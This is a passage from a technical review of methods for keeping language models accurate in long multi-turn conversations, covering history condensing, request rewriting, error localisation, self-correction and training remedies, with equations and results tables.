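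In ten-turn conversations, the method cut the history by up to 72%. Scores on ten sets of tasks changed little overall, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The largest gain in accuracy, from 81.1% to 86.8% on Actions, amounted to three more successes in 53 conversations. On questions about a document the user supplied in the first turn, the average rating fell from 8.6 to 7.9 out of 10.

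Condensing the history can greatly reduce scores on some tasks. The rule left the history unchanged on Data-to-text and Summary, and when Singh and colleagues switched it off, the Data-to-text score fell from 0.18 to 0.09. An instruction to summarise without the worked examples also did worse, because the summaries often left out the user's instructions. Dropping the oldest turns lowered GPT-4.1's score on Actions from 61.5% to 51.9%.

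Liu and colleagues likewise found little benefit from plain summaries. GPT-4o-mini's average score in sharded conversations rose only from 53.6 to 54.7, and its score on Database fell from 52.5 to 44.9. Huang and colleagues' summaries may have worked better because they shortened only the model's replies and left every user message intact.

An automatic summary can also preserve the error it should remove. In the parking bill conversation, a summary of the first exchange might read "The stay is 45 days", which keeps the wrong number and omits the two dates that could have exposed it. Similarly, in the packing list conversation, "The user is visiting Georgia in the US" would present the model's assumption as a fact from the user. Singh and colleagues ask the second model to keep the important points of each reply but don't ask it to check them, though they give examples in which condensing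 removed an early misinterpretation. Neither they nor Huang and colleagues report how often summaries keep or remove errors.

### Rewriting the request

In Liu and colleagues' remedy, a rewriting model, which they call the mediator, turns the transcript into a request. The assistant sees only that request and none of its own earlier replies.

The mediator follows rules that another model, the refiner, writes in advance. The refiner compares each failed conversation with the single message that succeeded on the same task, using five examples from each of four kinds of task. It then writes down what distinguishes the successful requests. One rule is to collect facts only from the user and ignore the assistant's replies and speculative examples.

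The mediator recovered more than half of the loss for all three models tested. GPT-5.2's score rose from 48.5 to 72.6. GPT-4o-mini scored 73.9 with the mediator but only 56.5 with Mem0, a system that stores facts about the user and retrieves them later. The facts were already in the context, so retrieving them again added little.

The rules may fit the benchmark better than they fit real users. The refiner learned them from the benchmark's instructions, and the benchmark's simulated users never refer back to the model's suggestions. If a real user wrote "let's go with your second idea", a mediator that ignored the assistant's replies couldn't include that idea in the request.

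Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, rewrite the request only when the model becomes less certain. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when the model gives one token a probability of 100% and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. For a reply of $n$ tokens, with $P_i(v)$ for the probability of word $v$ at position $i$, the average entropy at turn $t$ is:

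$$\bar H_t = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{v} P_i(v)\,\log P_i(v)$$

If $\bar H_t - \bar H_{t-1}$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the software resets the conversation:

1. The model rewrites all the user's messages so far as a single prompt.
2. A new instance of the model answers that prompt without seeing the old conversation.
3. The conversation continues from the new prompt and answer.

The threshold differs between models. Khalid and colleagues set it from the rises in entropy they observed on about 80 examples from maths problems.

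Across five sharded tasks, GPT-4o averaged 75.6 with ERGO, compared with 51.4 without it, 57.4 with SNOWBALL and 66.3 with RECAP. Its score with ERGO was close to the 79.2 it scored when it received all the pieces at once. But Khalid and colleagues took the comparison figures from Laban and colleagues' study instead of rerunning those conditions.

The reported gain of 24 points also seems too large for the number of resets. GPT-4o reset about once every 51 pieces, and a task has about six pieces, so at most 12% of conversations contained a reset. Resets could therefore have added at most about 12 points, half of the reported gain. Unless the resets clustered in a few tasks, which the average would not show, some difference in the set-up must account for the rest.

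A smaller test with Llama 3.1 8B is more informative because it compared different reset triggers under the same conditions. On Actions, ERGO, which resets when entropy rises, improved accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. Resetting at random times added 4.5 points and resetting after every five pieces added 8.5, though both methods reset more often than ERGO. Timing seems to matter, but the test covered only 50 questions per task. On Database, ERGO also beat the fixed schedule, but it reset more than twice as often, so the advantage may not have come from better timing.

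Rising entropy is a poor sign of lock-in because a locked-in model may be confidently wrong. When a model keeps repeating a planted wrong answer, as Gemma-2-9B did in Nam and colleagues' test, its entropy should be low, so ERGO would not trigger a reset.

ERGO can also discard too much. Khalid and colleagues acknowledge that it drops anything the model contributed, and that each rewrite can lose details from the user's messages. When they lowered the threshold for resetting to zero, ERGO reset Llama's conversations more often, but Llama did no better than at their chosen setting.

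### Finding the faulty step

Removing only the faulty step would preserve the rest of the work, but that step is hard to find, as Li and colleagues found when they edited single replies. In *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026) propose Loci, a method for conversations where the user wants one item from a known list, such as a particular flight.

In such a conversation, the assistant narrows the list of flights after each answer. If it misreads "not before 6 p.m." as "before 6 p.m.", the right flight drops off the list, and the user eventually rejects whatever the assistant proposes. The assistant can tell from the rejection that it made a mistake, but not where. Loci therefore takes each flight the user might have wanted and works out which of the assistant's updates would have to be wrong if the user wanted that flight.

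In the simplest version, with each update assumed to be 90% reliable, a flight's weight is the product of 0.9 for every update it satisfies and 0.1 for every update it violates. Dividing the weights by their total gives a probability $b(x)$ for each flight $x$. The probability that update $i$ is wrong is then:

$$c_i = \sum_{x \text{ violates } i} b(x)$$

Suppose the assistant has recorded that the flight must leave before 6 p.m., be direct and cost under £100. After the rejection, four flights remain possible. Two break only the departure time requirement, one breaks only the requirement to be direct, and one breaks both the direct requirement and the price limit. The first three have a weight of 0.081 each and the last has 0.009. The probability that a recorded requirement is wrong is therefore 64% for the departure time, 36% for the direct flight and 4% for the price limit.

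The software then looks at the most suspicious update. It deletes the update if the probability is above an upper threshold, leaves it in place if the probability is below a lower threshold, and asks the user to confirm if the probability is between the two. After deleting or checking one update, it moves on to the next.

Morosini and colleagues tested Loci on games of Twenty Questions, with Llama 3.1 8B playing both the assistant and the user. After the first wrong guess, the assistant needed an average of 8.1 further interactions to recover with Loci, compared with 20.2 when it checked its updates with the user one by one, starting with the latest, and 41.8 when it restarted. Across the four categories of objects, Loci needed 46% to 79% fewer interactions than the best alternative. When the assistant confirmed every suspected error with the user, it recovered in 41% fewer interactions with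 errors identified using Loci than with those Llama identified when asked which of its own updates were wrong.

Restarting doesn't always add so much work. In dialogues about services such as hotels, it took 3.2 interactions on average, compared with 2.6 for Loci, and deleting suspicious updates without checking them took even fewer. The assistant could recover a lost detail by asking one question, such as which part of town the user preferred. The work a reset adds therefore depends on how easily the user can supply the lost information again. A plan that took the user and assistant an hour to work out would be much harder to replace than a preferred area.

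Loci needs a list of everything the user might want, which doesn't exist for an essay or most programs. It also assumes that the user's goal stays fixed, so it would treat a change of mind as a misunderstanding. And the repair begins only after the user rejects a proposal, so it won't correct an error the user doesn't notice, such as a timeline that puts the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1991 instead of 1989.

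## Self-critique and step-by-step reasoning

A model could check its own work without waiting for the user to object, but it would be reading the same context that led to the error. In the parking bill conversation, a model that checks its last reply finds that £450 is correct for 45 days at £10 a day. The mistake is in the number of days, which comes from one turn earlier, and nothing in the transcript marks that number as doubtful.

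To correct the bill, the model has to notice that something is wrong, find the mistake in the day count, and replace the wrong figures with 46 days and £460. Most tests check only the final answer, so they can't show which of these skills a model lacks.

### Noticing, locating and replacing an error

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models treat an error differently when it appears to be their own. It placed the same wrong answer either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model then had to continue. In one example, the wrong answer was 1 + 1 = 3. The model corrected the error when it came from the user, but when it was in the model's own reply, the model ended the reply without correcting it.

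With $P_{\text{own}}$ and $P_{\text{user}}$ for the share of cases in which the model still reaches the right answer, Tsui defines:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P_{\text{own}}}{P_{\text{user}}}$$

A model that corrects 80% of the user's errors and 20% of its own has a blind spot of 75%, because its correction rate is 75% lower for its own errors. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason before replying.

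These models were often able to make the correction, because adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap. The table shows how often some of them reached the right answer after an error in their own reply, with and without "Wait", and how often a reasoning version of the same model did:

| Model | Error only (%) | "Wait" added (%) | Reasoning version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7 | 90.2 | 90.8 |
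| Phi-4 | 32.5 | 70.1 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7 | 86.8 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5 | 79.3 | 89.4 |

However, every reply in this benchmark contains an error, so making the model doubt its reply can only help. In a real conversation, "Wait" would also follow correct answers, and the benchmark doesn't measure how often a model would then abandon them.

The blind spot may also be smaller for errors in earlier turns. Tsui's test puts the user's error in a finished message and the model's error in a reply it is still writing, so, as Tsui acknowledges, the design can't separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of where it appears. In a long conversation, both errors would be in finished messages. Nam and colleagues planted wrong answers in finished messages, and on the shape problems these did about as much harm whether they came from the user or the model.

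Real mistakes are much harder for models to catch than planted ones. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if the user had made them. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. In the other cases, a model may not have known the right answer.

Models sometimes flag a glaring problem unprompted. When Huang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2's earlier replies with unrelated text, its output in one case included an apology and the words "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies".

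There is less evidence on locating errors. Tsui cites studies from 2024 that found self-correction unreliable without outside help, and others that attributed this to models' difficulty detecting and locating errors. In Li and colleagues' replays, a reply's position was a poor guide to its effect, so checking the latest replies first is not a reliable shortcut.

Correcting an error is a separate difficulty from noticing it. One of Tsui's test sets consists of maths solutions containing real errors by language models. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning showed no blind spot on this set, but it still reached the right answer only about two thirds of the time, whether the error was presented as its own or someone else's. In some of the failures, the model may not have noticed the error. But a model can also notice a problem and repair it badly. In the snowball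 problem, for example, patching the old answer changes it from three hours to 4.2, when the correct answer is five.

### Why reasoning helps in one test and not in another

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before each reply, and two findings about them seem to conflict. In Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task, Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were equally accurate at turn 100 whether none or all of their earlier totals were wrong. But in Laban and colleagues' sharded conversations, o3 kept 64% of its single-message performance and DeepSeek-R1 kept 61%, close to the 61% average for all 15 models.

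Part of the answer is that the two tests count different things as errors. The running-sum test counts only new mistakes, so the Qwen3 models could carry a planted error forward and still do well. In a sharded conversation, a false assumption that survives to the end can make the final answer wrong. The Qwen3 result is good evidence that reasoning can stop old errors from causing new ones, but not that the model corrects the old ones.

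The running sum is also unusually easy to recalculate from scratch, because the dictionary and the user's messages contain everything the model needs. Sinha and colleagues separately measured how many numbers a model could add in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 added over 100 and GPT-5 added 2,176, so a strong reasoning model at turn 100 could ignore its old totals.

It isn't clear that the Qwen3 models did this. Sinha and colleagues report that the reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers, which suggests the models calculated afresh. But the scoring rule penalises a model that returns to the true total after a wrong one. Since accuracy stayed stable, either the models used the last total or the researchers scored this test differently. Reporting how often the models gave the true total would show which.

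Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may have made the models aim at solving the task instead of continuing the text. The software also removes the model's reasoning from earlier turns, which may help the model think about each turn more independently. Writing out the steps isn't enough by itself, because ordinary models that the researchers prompted to do so still self-conditioned.

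Removing earlier reasoning could also do harm, since the model keeps its answer but loses the reasons for it. However, the measured effects are too small to explain the losses in sharded conversations. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that keeping the reasoning improved Qwen3 models by about 2% to 5% on multi-turn tool use. By comparison, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 97.0 to 47.5 in sharded conversations on Actions, which uses instructions from the same family of benchmarks. In *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026), keeping a Qwen model's reasoning during social conversations didn't help. The model scored 8.01 with it and 8.19 without it, a difference within the variation between runs.

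Laban and colleagues suggest that reply length is to blame. The two reasoning models' replies were 33% longer on average than the other models', and longer replies tend to contain more assumptions, which the model may later mistake for the user's requirements. In the running sum, each reply is a single number, which leaves no room for assumptions. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is only a correlation. The reasoning models did no worse than the others despite their longer replies, so either length matters little or the reasoning made up for it. A better test would compare the same model with thinking on and off while limiting the length of its visible replies.

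### Newer reasoning models

Reasoning models' own earlier replies can mislead them when a task is split across several turns. Huang and colleagues gave maths problems in pieces to four models, three of which were open reasoning models. Accuracy partly recovered when they left out the models' earlier replies. In one of the recovered cases, the model had carried a flawed argument through several turns and concluded that the problem was impossible.

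Later models have improved only modestly. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the sharded test with newer models and found an average loss of 33%, compared with 39% before. Some lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. Li and colleagues found smaller gaps for GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, but these are harder to interpret because the researchers limited each output to 1,000 tokens. If that limit included the reasoning, the models had little room for it.

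Reasoning doesn't reliably stop a model from acting too early either. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark for long dialogues, includes cases in which the model should wait until certain conditions are met. Turning on thinking improved results only slightly in these cases.

A possible reason is that models check their work less in a conversation. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) gave models maths problems either alone or in a multi-turn context. In the multi-turn context, one model's reasoning was 5.5% shorter up to its first candidate answer and 21.1% shorter after it. Other models showed the same trend. A model would normally double-check its first answer in the reasoning that follows it, so a long conversation may weaken self-checking when the context contains more errors to catch.

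### Asking the model to check again

Sinha and colleagues told models at each turn to verify their previous total and, if necessary, recalculate the whole sum before adding the next number. Gemma3 models that wrote out their working became more accurate in the early turns. But the checks made every reply longer, so these models ran out of context sooner and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved. They often failed at the check itself, sometimes because they made arithmetic mistakes while recalculating.

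He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, used a much vaguer request. They asked a multiple-choice question and then sent the same short message, such as "Think again", up to nine times, whether or not the answer was right. In a second version, they sent five messages, each with a reworded question. The table shows accuracy on the first turn and on the worst turn:

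| Model and test | "Think again" | "Are you sure?" | "You are wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, maths | 40.7 → 30.1 | 41.4 → 36.4 | 41.0 → 29.1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, maths | 30.3 → 24.6 | 31.6 → 26.8 | 31.5 → 19.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, maths, reworded | 81.6 → 72.5 | 81.2 → 71.5 | 80.4 → 50.0 |
| GPT-4o, general knowledge, reworded | 88.6 → 86.1 | 88.8 → 86.3 | 89.5 → 84.1 |

Accuracy went up and down across turns, so measuring the losses at the worst turn exaggerates them a little. But when He and colleagues repeated the question to Gemini without any such message, accuracy changed by only 0.2 to 2.8 points, so repetition alone doesn't explain a ten-point loss. All four models are now old, and the strongest, GPT-4o, lost the least.

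Asking for doubt can lower accuracy even if the model fixes some of its mistakes. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right, $s$ the chance that a recheck spoils a right answer, and $f$ the chance that it fixes a wrong one. After one recheck, the share of right answers is:

$$a' = a(1-s) + (1-a)f$$

This is higher than $a$ only if:

$$\frac{f}{s} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

Self-critique raises the accuracy of a model that is right 90% of the time only if the model fixes wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it spoils right ones. If it fixes half of its wrong answers, it must spoil fewer than about 5.6% of its right ones. A model that starts at 10% accuracy and also fixes half of its wrong answers would improve even if it spoiled every right one.

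With repeated rechecks, accuracy approaches $f/(s+f)$ whatever its starting point, where $f$ is the chance that a recheck corrects a wrong answer and $s$ is the chance that it changes a right answer to a wrong one. Suppose a model learns nothing from rechecking and sometimes switches to another option at random. With five options, a switch from a wrong answer has a one-in-four chance of being right, so $f = s/4$ and accuracy ends at 20%, the same as guessing. He and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.1-nano would end at 21.8% on the maths questions, which have five options, if someone kept telling it that it was wrong.

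Random switching also explains why rechecking can seem to help on very hard questions. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of expert-level questions, GPT-4.1-nano scored about 10% at first and gained about two points after rechecking. He et al. note that guessing could also produce such a rise.

"Think again" doesn't indicate whether the answer was right, but the model may still take it as a hint that the answer was wrong. Some of the loss may therefore be due to sycophancy rather than failed self-criticism. Researchers could separate the two by having the software trigger the recheck and telling the model that this happens after every answer.

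### What makes a critique useful

Outside feedback helps when it depends on whether the answer is right. If a programmer asks a model to revise its code only when the code fails a reliable test, correct programs stay as they are, so $s$ in the formula is zero and accuracy can't fall. Telling the model "You are wrong" after right and wrong answers alike doesn't have this benefit. Feedback that contains the correct value is better still, as in Serval's ledger, where the model dropped a planted wrong count soon after the messages stated the true one.

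A critic with a clean context is less likely to repeat the mistake. When Sinha and colleagues let Gemma3 12B see only the most recent turns of the running sum, it stayed accurate for longer the fewer turns it saw. Taking a majority vote among several replies to the same history helped only slightly, perhaps because all the replies started from the same misleading text. Hiding old turns works here because the task requires only the last total from the model's earlier replies.

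*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) replaced the conversation history with a verified summary of the current state. In 100-turn dialogues, accuracy was 55 percentage points higher with the summary than with the full history for Llama-3 70B, and 59 points higher for Gemma 3 12B. The summary was both shorter than the history and already checked, so the comparison can't show how much a clean context would help without the checking.

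Tsui suggests avoiding the blind spot by passing one model's output to a second model, which would critique it as outside input. But the low catch rate for real mistakes suggests that relabelling alone won't achieve much. The critic needs information that the first model lacked, or at least needs to solve the problem before seeing the first model's attempt.

When the user points to the faulty turn, the model doesn't have to find the mistake itself. In the parking bill conversation, "Please recount the days from 20 March to 5 May" would direct the model to the right calculation without giving the answer. Loci does something similar when it asks the user to confirm the most suspicious update. But if the user wrongly objects to the multiplication, the model may make a new mistake there and leave the old one in the day count.

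## Training models on multi-turn dialogue

Checks and resets are meant to limit the damage after a model has written a bad reply. Training could instead make bad replies rarer, or make the model less likely to be misled by its earlier replies.

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate sample replies in conversations whose earlier turns it usually didn't write. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, software scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. But Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* that most reinforcement learning for language models treats earlier turns as fixed text and trains a single reply. The model seldom has to continue a conversation in which it has already made mistakes, so it earns little reward for recovering from them.

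Ordinary training can leave a model as easy to mislead as before. Nam and colleagues trained small models on multiple-choice questions, then planted three wrong answers in the conversation history. Qwen3-4B averaged 58.8% on logic and science questions before training and 58.6% after, while Gemma-2-2B improved from 22.2% to 28.8%. When the wrong answer came from the user, Qwen2.5-3B's score on the kind of question it was trained on fell from 71.6% to 14.4%.

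Better training could still help models with tasks that arrive in pieces. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* found that accuracy on such tasks fell by over 20% on average when the model had one try at the final reply, but by under 7% when only one of eight tries had to be correct. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that a model sometimes produces, and these models did sometimes produce the right one.

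### Using the complete request as an anchor

*Breaking Contextual Inertia* used GPT-4o to classify why conversations ended in a wrong answer. The possible causes were a wrong earlier reply, an earlier reply that seemed right but was misleading, and a new mistake in the last turn. GPT-4o attributed 70% to 90% of the failures to earlier replies. The sample included only tasks that the tested model usually solved when it got the complete request.

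Those figures probably overstate how many failures the earlier replies caused. If the same mistake appears in turn 4 and in the last turn, a judge will blame turn 4, even if the model would have made the mistake anyway. Replacing the replies is a better test. In *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced Qwen3-8B's earlier replies with acknowledgements of the same length. Its accuracy on maths problems rose from 65.9% to 80.6%. Its accuracy with the complete request was 90.2%, so the replies accounted for about 60% of the loss. In Li and colleagues' replays, which covered six tasks and larger models, emptying the replies recovered only about a seventh of the loss.

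The training method in *Breaking Contextual Inertia* uses the model's response to the complete request as an anchor for its last reply in a conversation:

1. GPT-4o splits 800 school maths problems into at most ten pieces each. In some conversations, the user reveals the pieces one by one. In others, the user states the whole problem with wrong values and then corrects them one by one.
2. The researchers keep only conversations in which the model does worse than it does with the complete request.
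3. The model writes eight versions of the last reply, and each version gets a reward.

With $R_v = 1$ for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the reward for a reply of $n$ tokens is:

$$R = R_v + \frac{1}{G}\left(\prod_{k=1}^{n} p_0(w_k \mid x, w_1,\dots,w_{k-1})\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $x$ is the complete request, $p_0$ gives the model's probabilities before training, and $G$ is the number of versions, in this case eight. The bracketed term, raised to the power $1/n$, is the anchor. It is high if the model before training would have been likely to write the same reply after reading only the complete request.

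In one of the paper's examples, a patient has two physical therapy sessions a week for six weeks. Each session lasts two hours and costs $125 an hour, so the total is $3,000. In an earlier turn, the model had invented an insurance policy that covers 80%, and without the training its final answer was $600. The table shows how the reward would work with invented probabilities, if each reply were only three tokens long:

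| Last reply | Token probabilities given the complete request | Anchor | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.865 | 1.108 |
| Right method, slip in arithmetic | 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 | 0.600 | 0.075 |
| Deducts the invented insurance | 0.9, 0.8, 0.01 | 0.193 | 0.024 |

The complete request never mentions insurance, so the untrained model gives that token a very low probability. Training then compares each reward with the average of the eight. If all eight answers are wrong, a reward for correctness alone is zero for all of them, and the model learns nothing. The anchor still adds more to the reward for the arithmetic slip than for the invented insurance. Dividing the anchor by $G$ keeps it small enough that a correct reply always scores above average if at least one of the eight is wrong.

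The next table gives the average accuracy on three tests (maths in pieces, code in pieces, and maths with corrections), in per cent:

| Model | Before training | Reward for correctness only | With the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.9 | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.0 | 65.9 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.2 | 73.1 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.8 | 47.3 | 49.8 |

Rewarding correctness alone produced about 70% of the total improvement, so practice on multi-turn conversations seems to matter more than the anchor. Training models to imitate correct replies worked less well, and lowered Llama's score on maths with corrections from 58.5% to 51.9%.

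The models were trained only on maths, and most improved less on code than on maths. The benefit also carried over to reasoning. Although Qwen3-4B was trained with thinking switched off, its score with thinking switched on rose from 78.8% to 92.0% on maths problems given in pieces.

A version without the correctness reward did about as well, which could make the method useful where no answer key exists, but the researchers had still used correctness to select the conversations. When they dropped that selection too, this version only matched ordinary training with a correctness reward.

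### Rewarding the model for waiting

The anchor applies only to the last reply, so it doesn't directly discourage the guesses that came before it. Li, Chen and colleagues try to prevent those guesses with a method called RLAAR. In most of its training conversations, the user eventually reveals the whole task, and the last reply earns a reward of 1 if it is correct. The rest stop while parts of the task are still missing, and the last reply earns a reward of 1 only if it contains the word "Abstain".

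The model can't predict which turn will be the last. If only correct answers earn a reward, the safest policy is to answer at every turn. Adding a reward for abstaining makes it worthwhile to check first whether the information is complete. The model also writes every reply in these conversations, so the final reward affects its earlier replies.

Early in training, a model rarely reaches a correct answer in a long conversation, so there is little to reinforce. Training therefore starts with complete problems, and the average reward on these becomes the baseline. It then moves to problems split into two pieces and adds another piece whenever the reward reaches 80% of the baseline, up to five pieces. After that, the number of pieces varies at random. Qwen3-1.7B kept 71.9% of its single-message performance after this curriculum and 63.2% after training without it.

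The share of its single-message performance that Qwen3-8B kept when the message was split across turns rose from 62.6% to 75.1%, averaged over four tasks. The model also abstained in 73.4% of conversations with missing pieces, up from 33.5%. Accuracy rose from 46.1% to 63.2% on Database but only from 48.5% to 52.3% on Actions. Fine-tuning on replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro raised abstention to 49.0% and left the share of performance kept almost unchanged, at 62.7%.

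The proportion of conversations that reward abstaining matters a great deal, as these results for Qwen3-1.7B show:

| Conversations that reward abstaining | Single-message performance kept (%) | Abstained when pieces were missing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 58.8 | 23.0 |
| None | 64.3 | 17.4 |
| 10% | 71.9 | 68.4 |
| 20% | 70.8 | 69.5 |
| 30% | 62.6 | 72.8 |
| 40% | 47.1 | 80.3 |
| 50% | 27.4 | 92.8 |

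The step from none to 10% is better evidence that premature answers do harm than the correlations in Laban and colleagues' data, because here the researchers changed the training themselves. However, they tested only one small model, and counting early answers directly in the complete conversations would strengthen the case.

Li, Chen and colleagues say the collapse further down the table happens because abstaining is easier to learn than solving problems. The reward also favors abstaining if enough conversations reward it. Suppose a model can't tell whether it has all the pieces, and answers correctly 60% of the time when it has them. If 30% of conversations reward abstaining, always answering gives an average reward of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and always abstaining gives 0.30. At 40%, answering gives 0.36 and abstaining gives 0.40, so the model does better by never answering.

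*Breaking Contextual Inertia* argues that waiting can't help when a user states a complete problem with a wrong value and corrects it later, because the model was right to answer at first. The same paper tested CollabLLM, a method that trains a model to ask the user for more information. It left Llama 3.1 8B's multi-turn maths score almost unchanged, at 43.3% compared with 44.3%, whereas training with the anchor raised it to 65.4%. Asking probably added little because the simulated user was going to reveal the missing pieces anyway.

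### Learning from a cleaned history

Distillation trains a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to each next token. In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student, so its only advantage here is that its input is a cleaner version of the conversation.

In Lin and colleagues' version, canonical-context distillation, the student reads a sharded conversation that includes its own earlier replies and writes the final answer. A frozen copy reads only the complete request and gives its own probabilities at every position in that answer. With $h$ for the conversation and $x$ for the complete request, the loss is:

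$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_v p(v\mid h,w_1,\dots,w_{k-1})\,\ln\frac{p(v\mid h,w_1,\dots,w_{k-1})}{p_0(v\mid x,w_1,\dots,w_{k-1})}$$

This loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Dongre and colleagues used to measure drift, averaged over the positions in the answer. In the therapy example, suppose the copy gives $3,000 a probability of 98% and $600 a probability of 2%, while the misled student gives them 30% and 70%. The loss at that position is 2.13. If training moves the student to 90% and 10%, the loss falls to 0.08.

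The loss needs no answer key, but it also can't correct anything the model gets wrong when it reads the complete request. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 6,000 conversations, all about maths, and tested it on six tasks:

| Task | Complete request, before training | In pieces, before | In pieces, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 90.2 | 65.9 | 82.5 |
| Actions | 97.0 | 58.0 | 83.7 |
| Database | 88.0 | 54.3 | 70.0 |
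| Code | 70.4 | 33.2 | 49.4 |
| Data-to-text | 38.3 | 23.8 | 29.4 |
| Summary | 15.4 | 13.6 | 14.4 |

The transfer from maths to function calls and database queries suggests that the model learned a general skill in using the user's messages. The gain on Summary is small enough to be noise. Results also varied between models. Qwen3-4B improved from 46.8 to 81.9 on Actions but only from 55.2 to 56.9 on Math.

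Other ways of training on maths helped less. Fine-tuning on correct final answers to the same conversations left Qwen3-8B's Math score at 65.9. Reinforcement learning with a reward for correctness raised it to 74.8 but slightly lowered the average of the other five tasks. A larger teacher, with 14 billion parameters, didn't help either. The student reached only 69.9 on Math, perhaps because the two models phrase their answers differently.

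*MAIGO* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains the model's replies in the middle of the conversation as well as the last one. For a middle turn, the teacher is a slowly updated copy of the model that reads the user's messages so far and none of the model's replies. For the last turn, the teacher reads all the user's messages and a restatement of the complete task. In a fifth of the training steps, the model practises on complete requests so that it doesn't get worse at them.

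After training, Qwen2.5-7B's average score on four tasks given in pieces rose from 52.8 to 66.1, while its score on complete requests barely changed (79.3 before and 78.6 after). Its score on Actions rose most, from 17.8 to 46.8, but remained far below the 82 it scored with complete requests. Without training on middle turns, the average reached only 61.6, so those turns contributed about a third of the gain.

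Even so, the method can do little about a bad first reply. At the first turn there are no earlier replies to remove, so the teacher and the student receive the same input. If the teacher tends to guess, the student does too.

Zheng and colleagues also tried the anchor method on the same tasks, and it reached only 57.6. They trained with each method for 100 steps, but the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the model, was about 17 times higher for MAIGO, so the comparison may favour MAIGO.

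### Training on planted errors

An earlier line of work trained models to correct themselves. The best-known method is SCoRe, from *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The model answers a question twice, and the reward depends on how much the second answer improves on the first. Training keeps the first answer close to what the original model would write, because otherwise the model could increase its reward by giving a bad first answer.

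On MATH, a set of competition problems, second answers were 4.4 percentage points more accurate than first ones. Most of the improvement came from the model changing fewer of its right answers, with the share falling from 15.8% to 1.4%. The share of wrong answers it fixed rose from 9.5% to 14.5%. A supervised alternative did nearly as well at repairing programs from a fixed set, but it made the model worse at correcting its own answers.

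Nam and colleagues put the mistakes into the training prompts. They planted wrong answers in the assistant's history or in the user's message, and then rewarded the model for answering correctly anyway. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this raised accuracy by 43% in relative terms when the planted errors were the assistant's, and by 60% when they were the user's. The averages hide large differences. The table shows accuracy with three planted assistant errors, after ordinary training and after training with errors:

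| Model | Logic and science | Social reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.5 → 42.8 | 46.3 → 62.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 28.8 → 46.4 | 24.8 → 62.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6 → 58.4 | 47.3 → 65.2 |

Qwen3-4B, the strongest of the three on logic and science, gained nothing there.

Some of the other gains may come from a shortcut. If every planted answer is wrong, a model can learn to avoid whatever option the history contains. On GPQA Diamond, Gemma-2-2B's score rose from 4.0% to 33.8%, close to the 33.3% a model would score by ruling out the planted option and guessing among the other three. Planting the right answer in some of the training prompts would remove the shortcut.

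The training also helped less when models made their own mistakes over successive turns. Nam and colleagues explain that the training preserves an ability the model already has, so it doesn't help with questions the model can't solve.

### The risk of ignoring the history

In a sharded conversation, the user's messages contain the whole task, so a model could do well by ignoring its own earlier replies. Removing those replies works about as well as training. Lin and colleagues' trained model scored 82.5 on Math, compared with 80.6 for the untrained model with its replies replaced. When Zheng and colleagues deleted the replies without any training, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 60.2 to 78.0 on maths and from 16.8 to 54.5 on Actions. Their training brought it to 82.5 on maths and 46.8 on Actions, under slightly different scoring.

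A model that started afresh at every turn would be a problem in ordinary use, where users often build on earlier replies. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* offers some evidence that training with the anchor doesn't cause this. After training, final replies still closely resembled the previous reply when the history was good, and less so when it was bad. But two correct solutions to the same problem tend to look alike, so a model that started afresh every time could produce the same pattern.

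Lin and colleagues devised a more direct test. Partway through a maths conversation, the user asks the model to pick a random number and remember it. At the end, the user asks it to add that number to the answer to the problem. The number appears only in the model's own earlier reply, so the model has to use that reply. The trained model scored 82.5%, the same as without the extra task. Recalling a number is easier than judging which parts of an old plan still hold, but the result shows that the model doesn't completely ignore its earlier replies.

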